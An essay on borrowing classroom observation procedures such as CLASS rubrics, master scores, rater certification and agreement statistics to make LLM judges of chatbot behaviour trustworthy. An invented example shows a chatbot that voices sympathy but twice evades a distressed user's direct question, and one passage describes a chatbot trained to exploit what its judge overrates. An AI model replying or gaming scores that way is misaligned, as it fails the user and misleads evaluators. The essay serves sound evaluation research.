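# Classroom observation rubrics and rater reliability as a model for LLM judges of AI conversational behaviour

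## What a classroom observation instrument is and what an LLM judge is

A classroom observation instrument is a scoring guide that a trained observer uses to rate the interactions between a teacher and a class. School systems use the scores to coach teachers, to compare programmes and sometimes to decide which programmes keep their public funding. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores a text or conversation according to a rubric in its instructions. AI developers use LLM judges to score qualities such as tact or attentiveness across more conversations than people could read. Education researchers have worked for decades to make observers' scores trustworthy, using agreement statistics, expert reference scores, certification tests and repeated checks on working raters. AI developers often use LLM judges with far less checking. Whether the classroom procedures would make LLM judges'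 scores more trustworthy depends on how similar the two kinds of scoring are.

### The Classroom Assessment Scoring System

The Classroom Assessment Scoring System, or CLASS, is the most common instrument for observing how teachers and young children interact. Robert Pianta and Karen La Paro developed it at the University of Virginia and had an early version ready by 2003. *Standardized Classroom Observations from Pre-K to Third Grade* (Pianta, 2003) traces its scales to two large American research projects, a long-running federal study of early child care and a study of 240 pre-kindergarten classrooms in six states. An older instrument, the Early Childhood Environment Rating Scale, dealt largely with space, activities and materials. Pianta reasoned that most elementary classrooms already have the materials, and that how teachers use them is what matters for children. CLASS observers therefore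 score only interactions, such as someone reading with a child.

The 2003 version had fourteen scales, including "roteness" and four for school subjects. The 2008 pre-kindergarten version has ten dimensions (separately scored qualities) in three domains. Pianta and Hamre (2009), in *Conceptualization, Measurement, and Improvement of Classroom Processes*, reported that the three domains fitted scores from just under 4,000 preschool and elementary classrooms better than one or two broad factors did. The descriptions below condense those in *Quality of Instruction* (2018), a programme evaluation by Arlington Public Schools (APS) in Virginia.

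| Domain | Dimension | What the observer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional Support | Positive Climate | Warmth, respect and enjoyment between teacher and children |
| | Negative Climate | Expressed negativity: how often, how strong, of what kind |
| | Teacher Sensitivity | Awareness of children's needs and response to them |
| | Regard for Student Perspectives | Room for children's interests, views and autonomy |
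| Classroom Organization | Behavior Management | Clear expectations; prevention and redirection of misbehaviour |
| | Productivity | Good use of time and routines |
| | Instructional Learning Formats | Activities and materials that engage children |
| Instructional Support | Concept Development | Discussion that promotes thinking over rote learning |
| | Quality of Feedback | Responses that extend learning and encourage participation |
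| | Language Modeling | Talk that stimulates children's language |

Observers score each dimension from 1 to 7. According to the Office of Head Start, which oversees the US federal preschool programme for low-income families, a 1 or 2 means interaction is poor or largely missing, a 3 to 5 means effective interaction is mixed with periods when it fails or is absent, and a 6 or 7 means interaction is effective throughout the observation. Negative Climate is scored in reverse, so 1 is the best score.

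Observers work in cycles. In the Louisiana preschools described in *Measuring the Quality of Teacher-Child Interactions at Scale* (Vitiello, Bassok and colleagues, 2016), the observer watches and takes notes for 20 minutes, spends 10 minutes scoring the dimensions, then starts again. The classroom's score on each dimension is the average over cycles, so a teacher with 5, 4, 6 and 5 on Teacher Sensitivity gets a 5.0. The CLASS manual recommends four cycles. Head Start reviewers do only two per classroom so that they can see more classrooms, because they are scoring the whole organisation that runs the preschools. For reviews since August 2025, an organisation must compete for continued funding if it averages below 5 on Emotional Support, 5 on Classroom Organization or 2.5 on Instructional Support.

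### From notes to a score

A CLASS dimension is too broad to observe directly, so the developers divided each one into indicators, and each indicator into behavioural markers that an observer can see or hear. Teacher Sensitivity has four indicators: whether the teacher notices needs, whether she responds to them, whether her help resolves the problem, and whether the children seem comfortable. Teachstone, the company that the CLASS developers founded, lists the newer edition's markers in its *CLASS 2nd Edition Crosswalk* (2025), where the dimension is called Educator Sensitivity. The markers for awareness include checking in with children and noticing when one of them needs clarification, assistance or more challenge. The markers for comfort include children seeking support, participating freely and taking risks.

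Suppose an observer is watching free play. A boy's block tower collapses and he starts to cry. The teacher looks up from another table, goes over, tells him how maddening that is, and asks which block he would put at the bottom this time. He rebuilds it. A few minutes later a girl holds up a glue stick she cannot open. The teacher is reading to three other children and does not look round. After a while the girl puts the glue down and wanders off.

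The observer writes notes on both episodes under the relevant indicators, without scoring yet. *PreK Observation Notes*, a blank sheet for a single cycle, has a block for each dimension, with the markers in shorthand and space for notes beneath. At the end of the 20 minutes, the observer compares the notes on Teacher Sensitivity with the manual's descriptions of low, middle and high. The teacher helped the boy quickly, kindly and effectively, which fits the high range. But she missed the girl entirely, so her sensitivity was not consistent through the cycle, which counts against a 6 or a 7. The observer gives a 5, or perhaps a 4.

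The observer does not get that number by adding anything up, and must give one even after seeing no trouble at all. Gundling (2025), a newly certified observer, raised this case on Teachstone's online forum. A staff member answered that the teacher need not have a problem to solve, and that the observer can consider whether she was aware of the children's verbal and non-verbal cues.

A rubric alone is not enough, because two observers with identical notes could defend different scores. Hill, Charalambous and Kraft argued in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough* (2012) that a working system also needs a scoring design (how many raters watch how many lessons) and procedures for recruiting, training and certifying raters. For CLASS, Teachstone's *Supporting Rater Accuracy and Consistency in Classroom Observations* (2011) describes two days of training, a video test, periodic rechecks and yearly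 recertification. Bell, Dobbelaer and colleagues noted in *Qualities of classroom observation systems* (2019) that the field had no common specification of an observation system, and offered a definition and a framework for comparing them. In plain terms, an observation system is a rubric together with the training, certification, monitoring and scoring rules under which raters use it.

### The same steps with a language model

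Scoring with an LLM judge follows a shorter version of this routine. Someone writes a rubric, for example a scale from 1 to 7 for responsiveness, with descriptions of the low, middle and high ranges. A program then assembles a prompt, the input text for the model, from the rubric, the transcript of the conversation and an instruction to give a score, often with a short justification. The program extracts the score from the model's answer. Because the output can vary between runs, some evaluators run the same prompt several times and average the scores. CLASS observers also average over cycles, but each cycle covers new classroom behaviour, while repeated runs cover the same conversation.

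In an invented conversation, a woman writes to a chatbot at eleven at night. Her father went into hospital that afternoon, she cannot stop shaking, and she does not know whether to make the four-hour drive now or wait until morning. The chatbot replies that it is so sorry, that this must be terrifying and that her feelings are completely valid. It then offers five tips for calming down, including drinking a glass of water and writing in a journal. She writes back that she just needs to know whether to go tonight. The chatbot says again how hard this must be, tells her the decision is deeply personal and wishes her father well.

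The responsiveness rubric might borrow its indicators from Teacher Sensitivity: the chatbot notices what the user needs, it acts on that need, and the user's later messages suggest that the help was useful. Suppose the judge outputs a 6, with the justification that the chatbot validated the user's feelings and offered practical support. A human rater who took notes as the classroom observer did would also record the warm wording, but would record too that the woman asked her question twice without getting an answer, and that the chatbot never pointed out the danger of driving for four hours while shaking.

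So far this judge has a rubric and a scoring rule, but none of the other parts of an observation system. Nobody has tested it on conversations with known scores or arranged to test it again next month.

### Agreement, accuracy and validity

Agreement is how closely raters' scores match. If a second LLM judge also gives the conversation a 6, the two agree perfectly. If a third gives it a 5, that score is within one point of the others. Agreement is easy to measure because it requires only a second set of scores and no outside reference. Without an outside reference, though, agreement cannot show that a score is right, since all three judges may have mistaken sympathetic wording for help.

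Accuracy is how closely a rater's scores match the scores that the rubric, correctly applied, would give. Nobody can look those scores up, so observation systems substitute master scores, which the rubric's experts assign to recorded cases. Suppose the people who wrote the responsiveness rubric discuss the conversation and settle on a 3, because the chatbot was kind but left the user's one clear need unmet. The three judges are then off by three, three and two points, despite their agreement. Raters who all match the master score exactly must also agree with one another. But if any score within one point of the master score counts as accurate, two accurate raters can differ by two points, as when one gives a 2 and the other a 4 for a conversation with a master score of 3.

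Validity concerns what the scores mean and what people can reasonably conclude from them. If a different rubric defined responsiveness as acknowledging the user's emotions, 6 could well be the correct score, and the judges and the experts might all give it, but the woman would still not know whether to get into the car. A developer who took the 6 as evidence that the chatbot helps people in distress would be wrong. More rater training would not fix the mistake, because the fault lies in the rubric or in how the score is used. Much of the argument over the validity of CLASS is about whether children make more progress in classrooms with higher scores.

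### Training lineage

A classroom observer and a teacher have separate histories, but an LLM judge and the chatbot it scores may share training lineage. Two models share training lineage if they have training data or base weights in common, or if developers trained one on the other's outputs or judgements. Weights are the numerical settings a model acquires in training, and a developer can build several assistants on the same base set. Developers can also use one model's answers as training examples for another, or use a judge's scores as the reward signal when they train a chatbot.

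A judge can share more or less of its lineage with the chatbot it scores. Models from different companies may have little in common beyond a large overlap in public web text, while at the other extreme a model may score its own replies. In the invented conversation, the chatbot might open with sympathy because an earlier version of the judge gave such openings high scores during training. The score of 6 would then be weak evidence of responsiveness, because the chatbot would have been trained to produce what the judge tends to overrate. A second judge from the same family could well overrate the reply too.

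### The argument for borrowing the classroom procedures

The case for applying classroom procedures to LLM judges has four premises:

1. Interpersonal quality needs judgement; a count of behaviours does not capture it.
2. Observation systems make such judgement dependable.
3. An LLM judge does the work of a rater, since it applies a rubric to a record of an interaction and produces a score.
4. The procedures do not depend on the rater being human, or on the rater being independent of what it rates.

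If all four hold, developers can apply the procedures to LLM judges. Each is open to dispute, though the objections are not equally serious.

Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s related tallies of specific teacher behaviours to pupils' achievement, and a tally leaves less room for the observer's opinion than a rating does. In time sampling, an observer records at intervals which behaviours are occurring. Drawing on observations of roughly 2,500 elementary classrooms, Pianta and Hamre attributed 1 to 7 per cent of the variance in time-sampled codes to raters, against 4 to 14 per cent for global ratings like those in CLASS. But the time-sampled codes mostly reflected what was happening at that moment, while the ratings reflected more of what was stable about the teacher. The revisions to CLASS also give some reason to distrust tallies. Teachstone dropped eye contact from the markers of respect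 because its meaning varies between individuals and communities, and changed "warm, calm voice" to "warm voice" because warm voices can be loud. Still, Pianta and Hamre were comparing their own instrument with another method, and behaviours are easier to count in a transcript than in a classroom of young children, since whether a chatbot answered a direct question, for example, is close to a matter of fact.

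The reliability of observation systems seems to vary with the support raters get. Vitiello and colleagues compared two teams of raters, all of whom had passed the same CLASS test, in 85 Louisiana preschool classrooms. The researchers' own raters, who had extra practice and regular checks, agreed closely with one another. Their scores correlated with those of the local raters at only .19 to .40, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the gap may come from changes in the classrooms between visits, since the two teams did not have to visit on the same day, but probably not all of it does.

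An LLM judge, like a classroom observer, takes a rubric and a record and returns a score. Whether that makes it a rater depends largely on what counts as a rater's work. The score may reflect the length or polish of a reply, and the judge's written justification may not describe how it reached the score. Human observers raise similar doubts, which observation systems address by testing the observers' scores instead of inspecting their thoughts. Reasonable people disagree about whether this is enough for a language model.

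Of the four claims, the one most open to doubt is that the procedures work for any rater, human or not, independent or not. Certifying a rater for a year assumes that whoever passed the test in September is still scoring in March, but a company can replace the model behind a product name at any time. Lack of independence is a harder problem, because a second rater's agreement is informative only to the extent that the second rater would not have made the same mistake anyway. A mild form of this problem occurs in classroom systems. In four of the five Louisiana parishes, local raters at least sometimes knew the teachers they scored. A school district can send a rater who doesn't know the teacher, but a developer whose available judges all share a lineage with the chatbot has no such easy remedy. However, comparing a judge's scores with master scores from human experts does not require the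 judge to be independent of the chatbot, because the master scores come from neither of them. The premise may therefore hold for some of the procedures and fail for others.

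## Agreement between raters and what the statistics hide

Researchers usually check agreement first when they evaluate a group of raters, and with LLM judges they often check nothing else. There are at least half a dozen ways to calculate agreement, and for the same scores one may give a nearly perfect result while another gives one no better than chance. A published figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which statistic it is and which scores it was calculated from.

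### Exact and within-one agreement

Exact agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same score. Within-one agreement also counts scores that differ by one point. CLASS researchers mostly report within-one agreement because the dimensions are broad and one careful observer can easily give a 4 where another gives a 5. The usual standard is 80 per cent, both when comparing a trainee's scores with master scores and when comparing two working raters with each other.

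That standard is easier to meet when raters use less of the scale. Two people who picked numbers from 1 to 7 at random would land within a point of each other only 39 per cent of the time. But suppose two raters have noticed that most classrooms get a 5, and they score a lesson without watching it. Each independently picks a score at random, with a 25 per cent chance of a 4, a 50 per cent chance of a 5 and a 25 per cent chance of a 6. They differ by more than a point only when one picks a 4 and the other a 6, which has a probability of 2 × .25 × .25, or .125. Their within-one agreement is therefore 87.5 per cent, comfortably above the standard. If one of them gives every lesson a 5, it rises to 100 per cent.

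### Correcting for chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a remedy in 1960. His kappa compares the agreement that two raters reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance, given how often each of them uses each score:

κ = (O − C) / (1 − C)

O is the observed exact agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the two raters' rates of use for each score and adding the products gives C. For the raters with the cards, C is .25² + .50² + .25², or .375. Because they draw at random, O is also .375 in the long run, and kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

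Kappa treats a one-point disagreement and a five-point disagreement as equally serious. In *Exploring Differences in Measurement and Reporting of Classroom Observation Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wilhelm, Rouse and Jones (2018) simulated scores for 100 classrooms on an invented instrument with ten rubrics, each scored from 0 to 4. A second simulated rater agreed with the first in 60 per cent of cases and differed in the rest, by one point in some simulations and by two in others. Kappa hardly changed, at .46 and .47, but the rank correlation between the two raters, which measures how similarly they ordered the classrooms, fell from .83 with one-point differences to .31 with two-point differences.

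The larger misses also weakened later analyses more. Wilhelm and colleagues generated pupil achievement scores that correlated at about .40 with the first rater's scores. When they averaged the two raters' scores, the correlation was .38 with one-point misses and .32 with two-point misses. Raters who gave identical scores 90 per cent of the time but missed by two points otherwise did no better than raters who gave identical scores 60 per cent of the time and missed by one point otherwise.

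Weighted kappa takes the size of a miss into account:

weighted κ = 1 − Σ w(i,j) o(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) e(i,j)

Here o(i,j) is the share of cases that the first rater scored i and the second scored j, e(i,j) is the share expected by chance, and w(i,j) is the penalty for that pair of scores. With quadratic weights the penalty is (i − j)², so a three-point disagreement gets nine times the penalty of a one-point disagreement. The top sum is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores, and the bottom sum is the average expected if their scores were paired at random. The raters with the cards also get 0 on this statistic.

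### Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats scores as quantities. It divides the variance in a set of scores into differences between cases (B), differences in the raters' severity (S) and everything left over (E). For a single rater,

ICC = B / (B + S + E)

The ICC for the average of several raters divides S and E by the number of raters, so it is higher than the ICC for a typical single rater. Some researchers leave S out, in which case a rater who is always two points harsher than everyone else doesn't lower the ICC. A constant difference like this doesn't lower an ordinary correlation either.

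Because B is in the formula, the ICC depends on how much the cases differ as well as on how closely the raters agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from six standard test sets. On pairs of sentences scored for similarity, the models' average score differed from the students' average by 10.2 per cent of the scale, and the ICC between the two averages was .91. On open-ended chatbot answers, the gap was smaller, at 8.5 per cent, but the ICC was only .52, probably because the answers differed less in quality and smaller errors were enough to change their order.

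Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, much like weighted kappa. It works with any number of raters, even when some scores are missing, and researchers can choose a distance measure that suits the scale. The expected disagreement comes from all the raters' pooled scores, so alpha doesn't show which raters are harsher.

| Statistic | What it measures | What it ignores |
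|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of identical scores | Chance; the size of misses |
| Within-one agreement | Share of scores at most one point apart | Chance; every one-point miss |
| Cohen's kappa | Exact agreement beyond chance | The size of misses |
| Weighted kappa | Closeness of scores beyond chance | Whether the spread comes from cases or from pooled dimensions |
| Intraclass correlation | Share of variance due to differences between cases | The size of errors in scale points |
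| Krippendorff's alpha | Closeness beyond chance, for any number of raters | Which rater differs from the rest |
| Correlation | Whether raters order cases alike | Constant differences in severity |

### When almost every case gets the same score

CLASS observers rarely see open hostility, so nearly all classrooms get a 1 or 2 on Negative Climate. Evaluators who check chatbots for dangerous replies have a similar problem, because most replies are harmless. When most ratings are the same, raw agreement is high almost automatically, but kappa can be very low. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its human validation sets contain mostly one label by design. It instead uses PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement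 in ways that a dominant label does not inflate.

A hypothetical case suggests some caution about the common view that low kappas of this kind are a statistical quirk. Two judges read 200 conversations and flag any in which the chatbot encouraged a delusion. Each flags ten, with none in common. They still agree on 180 conversations, or 90 per cent. Chance agreement is 90.5 per cent, so kappa is −.05. PABAK is .80 and AC1 is .89, which both look excellent, but kappa is the better warning here because the judges have not agreed on a single dangerous conversation.

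Kappa is also unstable here. If both judges had flagged five of the same conversations, raw agreement would have been 95 per cent and kappa .47, so a few conversations can move kappa across half its positive range. A developer who needs to find rare failures would learn more from counts of the conversations that both judges flagged and those that only one flagged.

### Pooling dimensions

Researchers often pool the scores from all of a rubric's dimensions and calculate one coefficient. Suppose a rubric for chatbots has one dimension for courtesy and another for asking useful follow-up questions. Chatbots are nearly always courteous, so two judges each toss a coin to choose between 6 and 7 for every conversation. Chatbots rarely ask useful follow-up questions, so on that dimension each judge tosses a coin to choose between 2 and 3. Within each dimension, kappa is 0.

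In the pooled scores, the two judges differ by one point half the time and otherwise match when they rate the same conversation on the same dimension, so the average squared difference is 0.5. Pairing the pooled scores at random would often match a 7 with a 2, and the average squared difference would be 8.5. Quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/8.5, or .94. This value reflects only that both judges give higher scores for courtesy than for follow-up, which they could do without reading any of the conversations.

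Something similar but milder seems to have happened with real CLASS scores. In *Systematic observation to measure teaching quality in different contexts*, Kohake (2024) had two raters independently score 110 stretches of video from German science lessons, physical education lessons and children's sports training. Within-one agreement was 94 per cent and the ICC over all dimensions was .90. The separate ICCs for each of the eight dimensions scored in every setting were lower, ranging from .46 to .73. Average scores ran from 1.2 on Negative Climate to 6.3 on Behavior Management, so raters could reach a high pooled ICC partly by knowing which dimensions usually score high.

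The weakest result in Kohake's data was for Instructional Learning Formats in sports training, where the raters were within one point of each other 88.5 per cent of the time but the ICC was .18. Kohake concluded that the raters were reliable, and noted that small samples and similar cases lower the ICC. That is a fair defence of the raters, but if the coaches really were much alike on this dimension, the scores still could not show which of them was better.

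Pooled figures can overstate agreement between language models in the same way. In the study by Li and colleagues, the panel of six models had an ICC of .94 over all 150 items, but only .63 on chatbot answers alone and .57 on summaries of news articles. The student panel had .90 and .93 on the same two tasks. The comparison slightly favours the students, because there were twelve of them and only six models. If the figures are for panel averages, as they appear to be, six students would have had about .82 and .87, so most of the gap remains. On the same assumption, a single model would have had only about .2 on either task.

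The remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each dimension, as *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) does with quadratic-weighted kappa before grouping the results. The differences between dimensions can be large. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as judges of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas with a human consensus were .56, .68 and .75, but kappas on single criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, ranged from .34 to 1.00.

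### What classroom researchers report

Wilhelm and colleagues also reviewed ten years of two leading journals, one on mathematics education and one on reading, and found 17 studies that used classroom observation scores in a statistical analysis. Five gave no agreement figure for the scores they analysed, seven gave exact agreement alone, three gave kappa alone and two gave both. None gave an ICC or a correlation for those scores, so readers usually could not tell whether the raters' disagreements were large or small.

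The two studies that reported both exact agreement and kappa show why one figure is not enough. In one of them, raters agreed exactly on 62.6 per cent of scores for one rubric and 77.4 per cent for another, with kappas of .41 and .48. Agreement was about 15 points higher on the second rubric but kappa rose by only .07, because chance agreement was about 37 per cent on the first rubric and, by the same arithmetic, about 57 per cent on the second. In both studies, raters had reached 80 per cent exact agreement in training but fell below it when they scored the real lessons.

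Researchers commonly treat .70 or .80 as good enough, whichever statistic they use. Wilhelm and colleagues searched textbooks and asked methodologists where these cut-offs came from, and found no agreed answer. They suspect someone borrowed the cut-offs from rules for the internal consistency of tests. They recommend publishing the exact figures with a measure of how consistently raters order the cases.

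Norwegian researchers who used the secondary-school version of CLASS followed its manual in reporting within-one agreement. Pairs of raters scored 80 video segments from ten teachers. Average agreement ranged from 67 to 85 per cent across the broad domains, but agreement on single dimensions in single segments ranged from 30 to 100 per cent. The researchers judged this satisfactory overall but noted that raters found the instructional dimensions hard. Without a chance-corrected figure, it is difficult to tell how much of the agreement arose because raters gave most scores in the same part of the scale.

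### Whether one model can have inter-rater reliability

All these statistics need at least two sets of scores, and a developer may have only one LLM judge. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, argued that inter-rater reliability is the wrong tool for this case because it assumes several human evaluators rather than one model that may be biased. They proposed measuring the model's consistency with itself instead. They asked three small open models to pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, and ran every prompt 100 times. They measured consistency with McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in the combined runs comes from something the runs share. Omega ranged from .42 to .80. When they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, every run came out the same and omega was 1.

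One reply to the objection is that repeated runs can stand in for raters, and a developer can always add more judges. Repeated runs are a useful test of a judge's consistency because each run of a model starts afresh, whereas a human observer who scores a tape twice may remember the first score. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the models had to say whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, alpha between runs was .33, .63 and .79. When they had to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie, alpha was .27, .51 and .56. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61 per cent of the conversations.

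A single score from such a judge depends partly on chance, and averaging over several runs helps. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that, on the summaries, a majority vote over three runs raised the models' accuracy against human labels by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. They also found that turning the randomness off lowered accuracy by less than a point compared with a typical single run, which seems weak evidence against turning it off. Their models are also well behind the current best.

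Newer models at temperature zero are much steadier. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured 17 judges in this way on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot conversations with human verdicts, and found between-run alphas of .89 to .99. But the steadiest judge, a small model called Qwen 3 8B with an alpha of .99, was also the most biased towards one position. It changed its verdict in 19 per cent of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two conversations, a bias that another run in the original order would never have revealed.

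In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) explains why running an LLM judge more times cannot separate its habits from the qualities of the texts it scores. The same model and prompt produce every score, so the habits never vary and no statistic can isolate them. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. The judge was wrong on 4.7 per cent of the items, nearly always because it accepted a claim that the answer did not contain. KR-20, a common measure of how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it, was .522 for the judge's verdicts and .523 for the correct ones. In simulations that held the judge's error rate constant, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

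Zhu concludes that a developer needs either correct labels or some variation in the judge, such as several wordings of the same prompt. Zhu proposes a study of wordings but did not carry one out. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's objection is therefore partly right. Repeated runs of one model are not separate raters, so agreement among them should not be called inter-rater reliability. But their own measure has the same limitation, and a developer can use several different judges and calculate ordinary inter-rater statistics.

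Even with several judges, the agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compared simulated interviews and gave the same verdict in 30.5 to 76.5 per cent of cases, depending on which interviews they were comparing. GPT-4o called a tie about a third of the time. When a tie counted as agreeing with any verdict, the range rose to 86.5 to 99 per cent. Under that rule, a judge that always answered "tie" would agree with every other judge, like the rater who gives every classroom a 5. Comparing judges also cannot reveal an error that they all make.

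### Agreement with human raters

Developers most often want to know whether a judge agrees with people. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with the human verdicts in MT-Bench and found raw agreement of 79 to 85 per cent but kappas of only .38 to .51. They concluded that a judge with 85 per cent agreement has a kappa of about .48, and attributed the difference to agreement expected by chance.

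That explanation does not fit their own figures. They take chance agreement on MT-Bench's three labels (first conversation better, second better, tie) to be about a third. With 85 per cent observed agreement, kappa would then be (.85 − .33) / (1 − .33), or .78. For kappa to be as low as .48, chance agreement would have to be 71 per cent.

Ties probably explain the rest of the drop. The raw figure leaves out cases the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-4 agreed with humans 85 per cent of the time without ties and 66 per cent with them. At 66 per cent agreement, the formula gives a kappa of .49. On these numbers, roughly half of the drop comes from counting the ties and half from correcting for chance. On RewardBench, another of the test sets Norman and colleagues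 used, every pair has a better and a worse answer, and the gap between agreement and kappa averaged only about ten points. Their advice to publish kappa beside raw agreement is still sound, provided that both figures cover the same cases.

A kappa near .5 can also be close to the best available. Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of only .48 between the human raters of MT-Bench, although individual humans matched the majority verdict 83 per cent of the time. Each person's vote counted towards that majority, which may explain some of the difference. Their best model had an alpha of .43 with the humans, so it agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. A developer who required .80 from a judge on this task would be setting a higher standard than the human raters met.

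Correlation is an easier test to pass than agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models, and 36 correlated with human scores at .80 or better. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a second test, which compared their kappas with those between humans.

The judge's scale also matters. Li and colleagues had students and models score every item from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The ICC between the two groups' averages was .85, .81 and .84, respectively. They recommend the shortest scale, but the differences are small, and on chatbot answers the 0 to 10 scale did best. They did not test the seven-point scale that CLASS uses. The models' inconsistency across scales is more worrying. If a longer scale only stretched the scores, a model's scores on the three scales would match almost perfectly after conversion. On chatbot answers, the average ICC between a model's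 own scores on different scales was .74, and for the weakest model it was .48. Evaluations that use the same judge on different scales may therefore not be comparable.

A judge's measured agreement with humans depends on how the evaluator combines the human ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51 per cent. Matching at least one expert gets easier as the experts disagree more, so a judge can look best on the cases where the right score is least clear.

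## Training and certifying raters against expert scores

When experts disagree about a conversation, an LLM judge's measured accuracy depends on which expert's score it is compared with. Designers of observation systems deal with this by having experts settle the master scores before any rater starts work.

Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Nearly 3,000 American teachers volunteered for it. The project's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012) reports that ETS, a testing organisation, trained more than 900 observers. Raters scored 7,491 lesson videos at least three times each, using CLASS, another general rubric called the Framework for Teaching, and rubrics for particular subjects.

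### How experts settle a master score

*Foundations of Observation* (Joe, Tocci and colleagues, 2013) describes how the MET experts worked. Two or more people who knew the rubric well separately watched the same stretch of video, usually 15 minutes long. Each wrote down the evidence and when it occurred, assigned it to a dimension and gave a score. Then they met to compare notes.

In the free-play lesson with the collapsing tower, one expert might give Teacher Sensitivity a 5 and another a 4, because only one noticed the girl with the glue stick. They would replay those minutes, agree that the teacher had missed her, settle on a score and write down their reasons. If experts cannot agree, more experts score the video from scratch and join the discussion. Experts also discuss scores that match, since two people can give a 5 for different reasons.

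Experts who work together for a long time may drift from the rubric together, or one may start deferring to the other. In either case, they will appear to agree well. Joe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the pairs regularly. Two to six experts attended each MET meeting, and when there were only two, another expert checked the result. They produced at least 50 scored videos for each rubric, chosen to cover every score level. A master score is still a negotiated human judgement, and Joe and colleagues acknowledge that little research supports their recommendations. A separate panel could usefully score the same videos to test how often its agreed scores match the master scores.

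### Training and the certification test

Most trainees have worked in schools and already have firm views about good teaching. Joe and colleagues say that training is as much about unlearning old habits as about learning new definitions. They suggest that trainees begin by sorting written evidence by rubric dimension. On a five-point rubric, trainees can then watch clear examples of a 1, a 3 and a 5 before moving on to the levels in between. Trainees also score practice videos and compare their evidence with the experts' reasons. MET raters also took an online course on bias, which nobody could fail. In it, they listed their personal "triggers", features of a lesson that might push their scores up or down for no good reason.

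Observers next take a certification test, which in Teachstone's current version for CLASS has five videos of 15 to 20 minutes. They take it alone, though they may consult the manual, and they see no results until they have scored all five videos. To pass, an observer must come within one point of the master score on 80 per cent of all scores, and on at least two of the five videos for each dimension. Anyone who fails three times must repeat the training. The yearly recertification test has the same format.

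An observer scores five videos on ten dimensions, and 40 of those 50 scores must be within one point of the expert score. An observer could miss by two points or more on three of the five videos for each of Concept Development, Quality of Feedback and Language Modeling, and still pass with 41. Those three dimensions make up all of Instructional Support, so passing is weak evidence that an observer can score that domain.

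*Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* (2024) reports that between 56 and 83 per cent of trainees in the MET project passed after two attempts, depending on the rubric. The CLASS developers first required 80 per cent of a trainee's scores to be within one point of the master score, then lowered the requirement to 70 per cent so that more people would pass. The Framework for Teaching has only four score levels, and its developers required trainees to match the master score exactly on at least half of scores and to miss by two points or more on no more than a quarter.

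The tests may also overstate how accurate raters will be on the job. Joe and colleagues advise test writers to leave out videos with unusual features and borderline videos, in which the teaching falls between two score levels. This is fair to trainees, since a borderline lesson has no clearly correct score, but working raters have to score such lessons.

White (2018), in *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments*, argued that pass marks are too low and not tied to any stated level of skill. White simulated trainees who could properly score only one item in five and otherwise gave the most common score on that dimension. When the test videos resembled ordinary lessons, 94 per cent of these trainees passed the CLASS test. Test videos that span the whole scale make this guessing much less effective, but trainees then spend part of the test on lessons they will seldom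 see.

Real trainees evidently do not all guess this cleverly, or fewer of them would have failed in the MET project. White proposes first deciding how accurate raters must be for a given purpose, then working out the pass mark. A district that uses scores to dismiss teachers needs more accurate raters than one that uses them to start a conversation with a coach.

### Checks on working raters

Observation systems add further checks once the real work has begun.

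| Check | When it happens | What the rater's scores are compared with | Whether the rater knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration session | Daily in the MET project; often quarterly for CLASS | Master scores | Yes |
| Validation video | During ordinary scoring | Master scores | No |
| Double scoring | On a sample of ordinary lessons | Another rater's scores | Usually not |
| Recertification | Yearly for CLASS | Master scores | Yes |

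MET raters had to pass a calibration test each day before they could work and be paid. People may take more care under that pressure than they do later in the day. Validation videos avoid this problem because they look like any other video, but they are rare. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* names only two projects that used them, the MET project and an international video study by the OECD. Double scoring is much more common because it needs no master scores, but without them it measures agreement between raters, not accuracy.

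Results from training may not predict results on the job. *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings* (2026) examined observations by practitioners in a middle-income country and found reliabilities from 0 to .75, depending partly on whether the observations took place during training or in normal work.

### How much a few videos reveal about a rater

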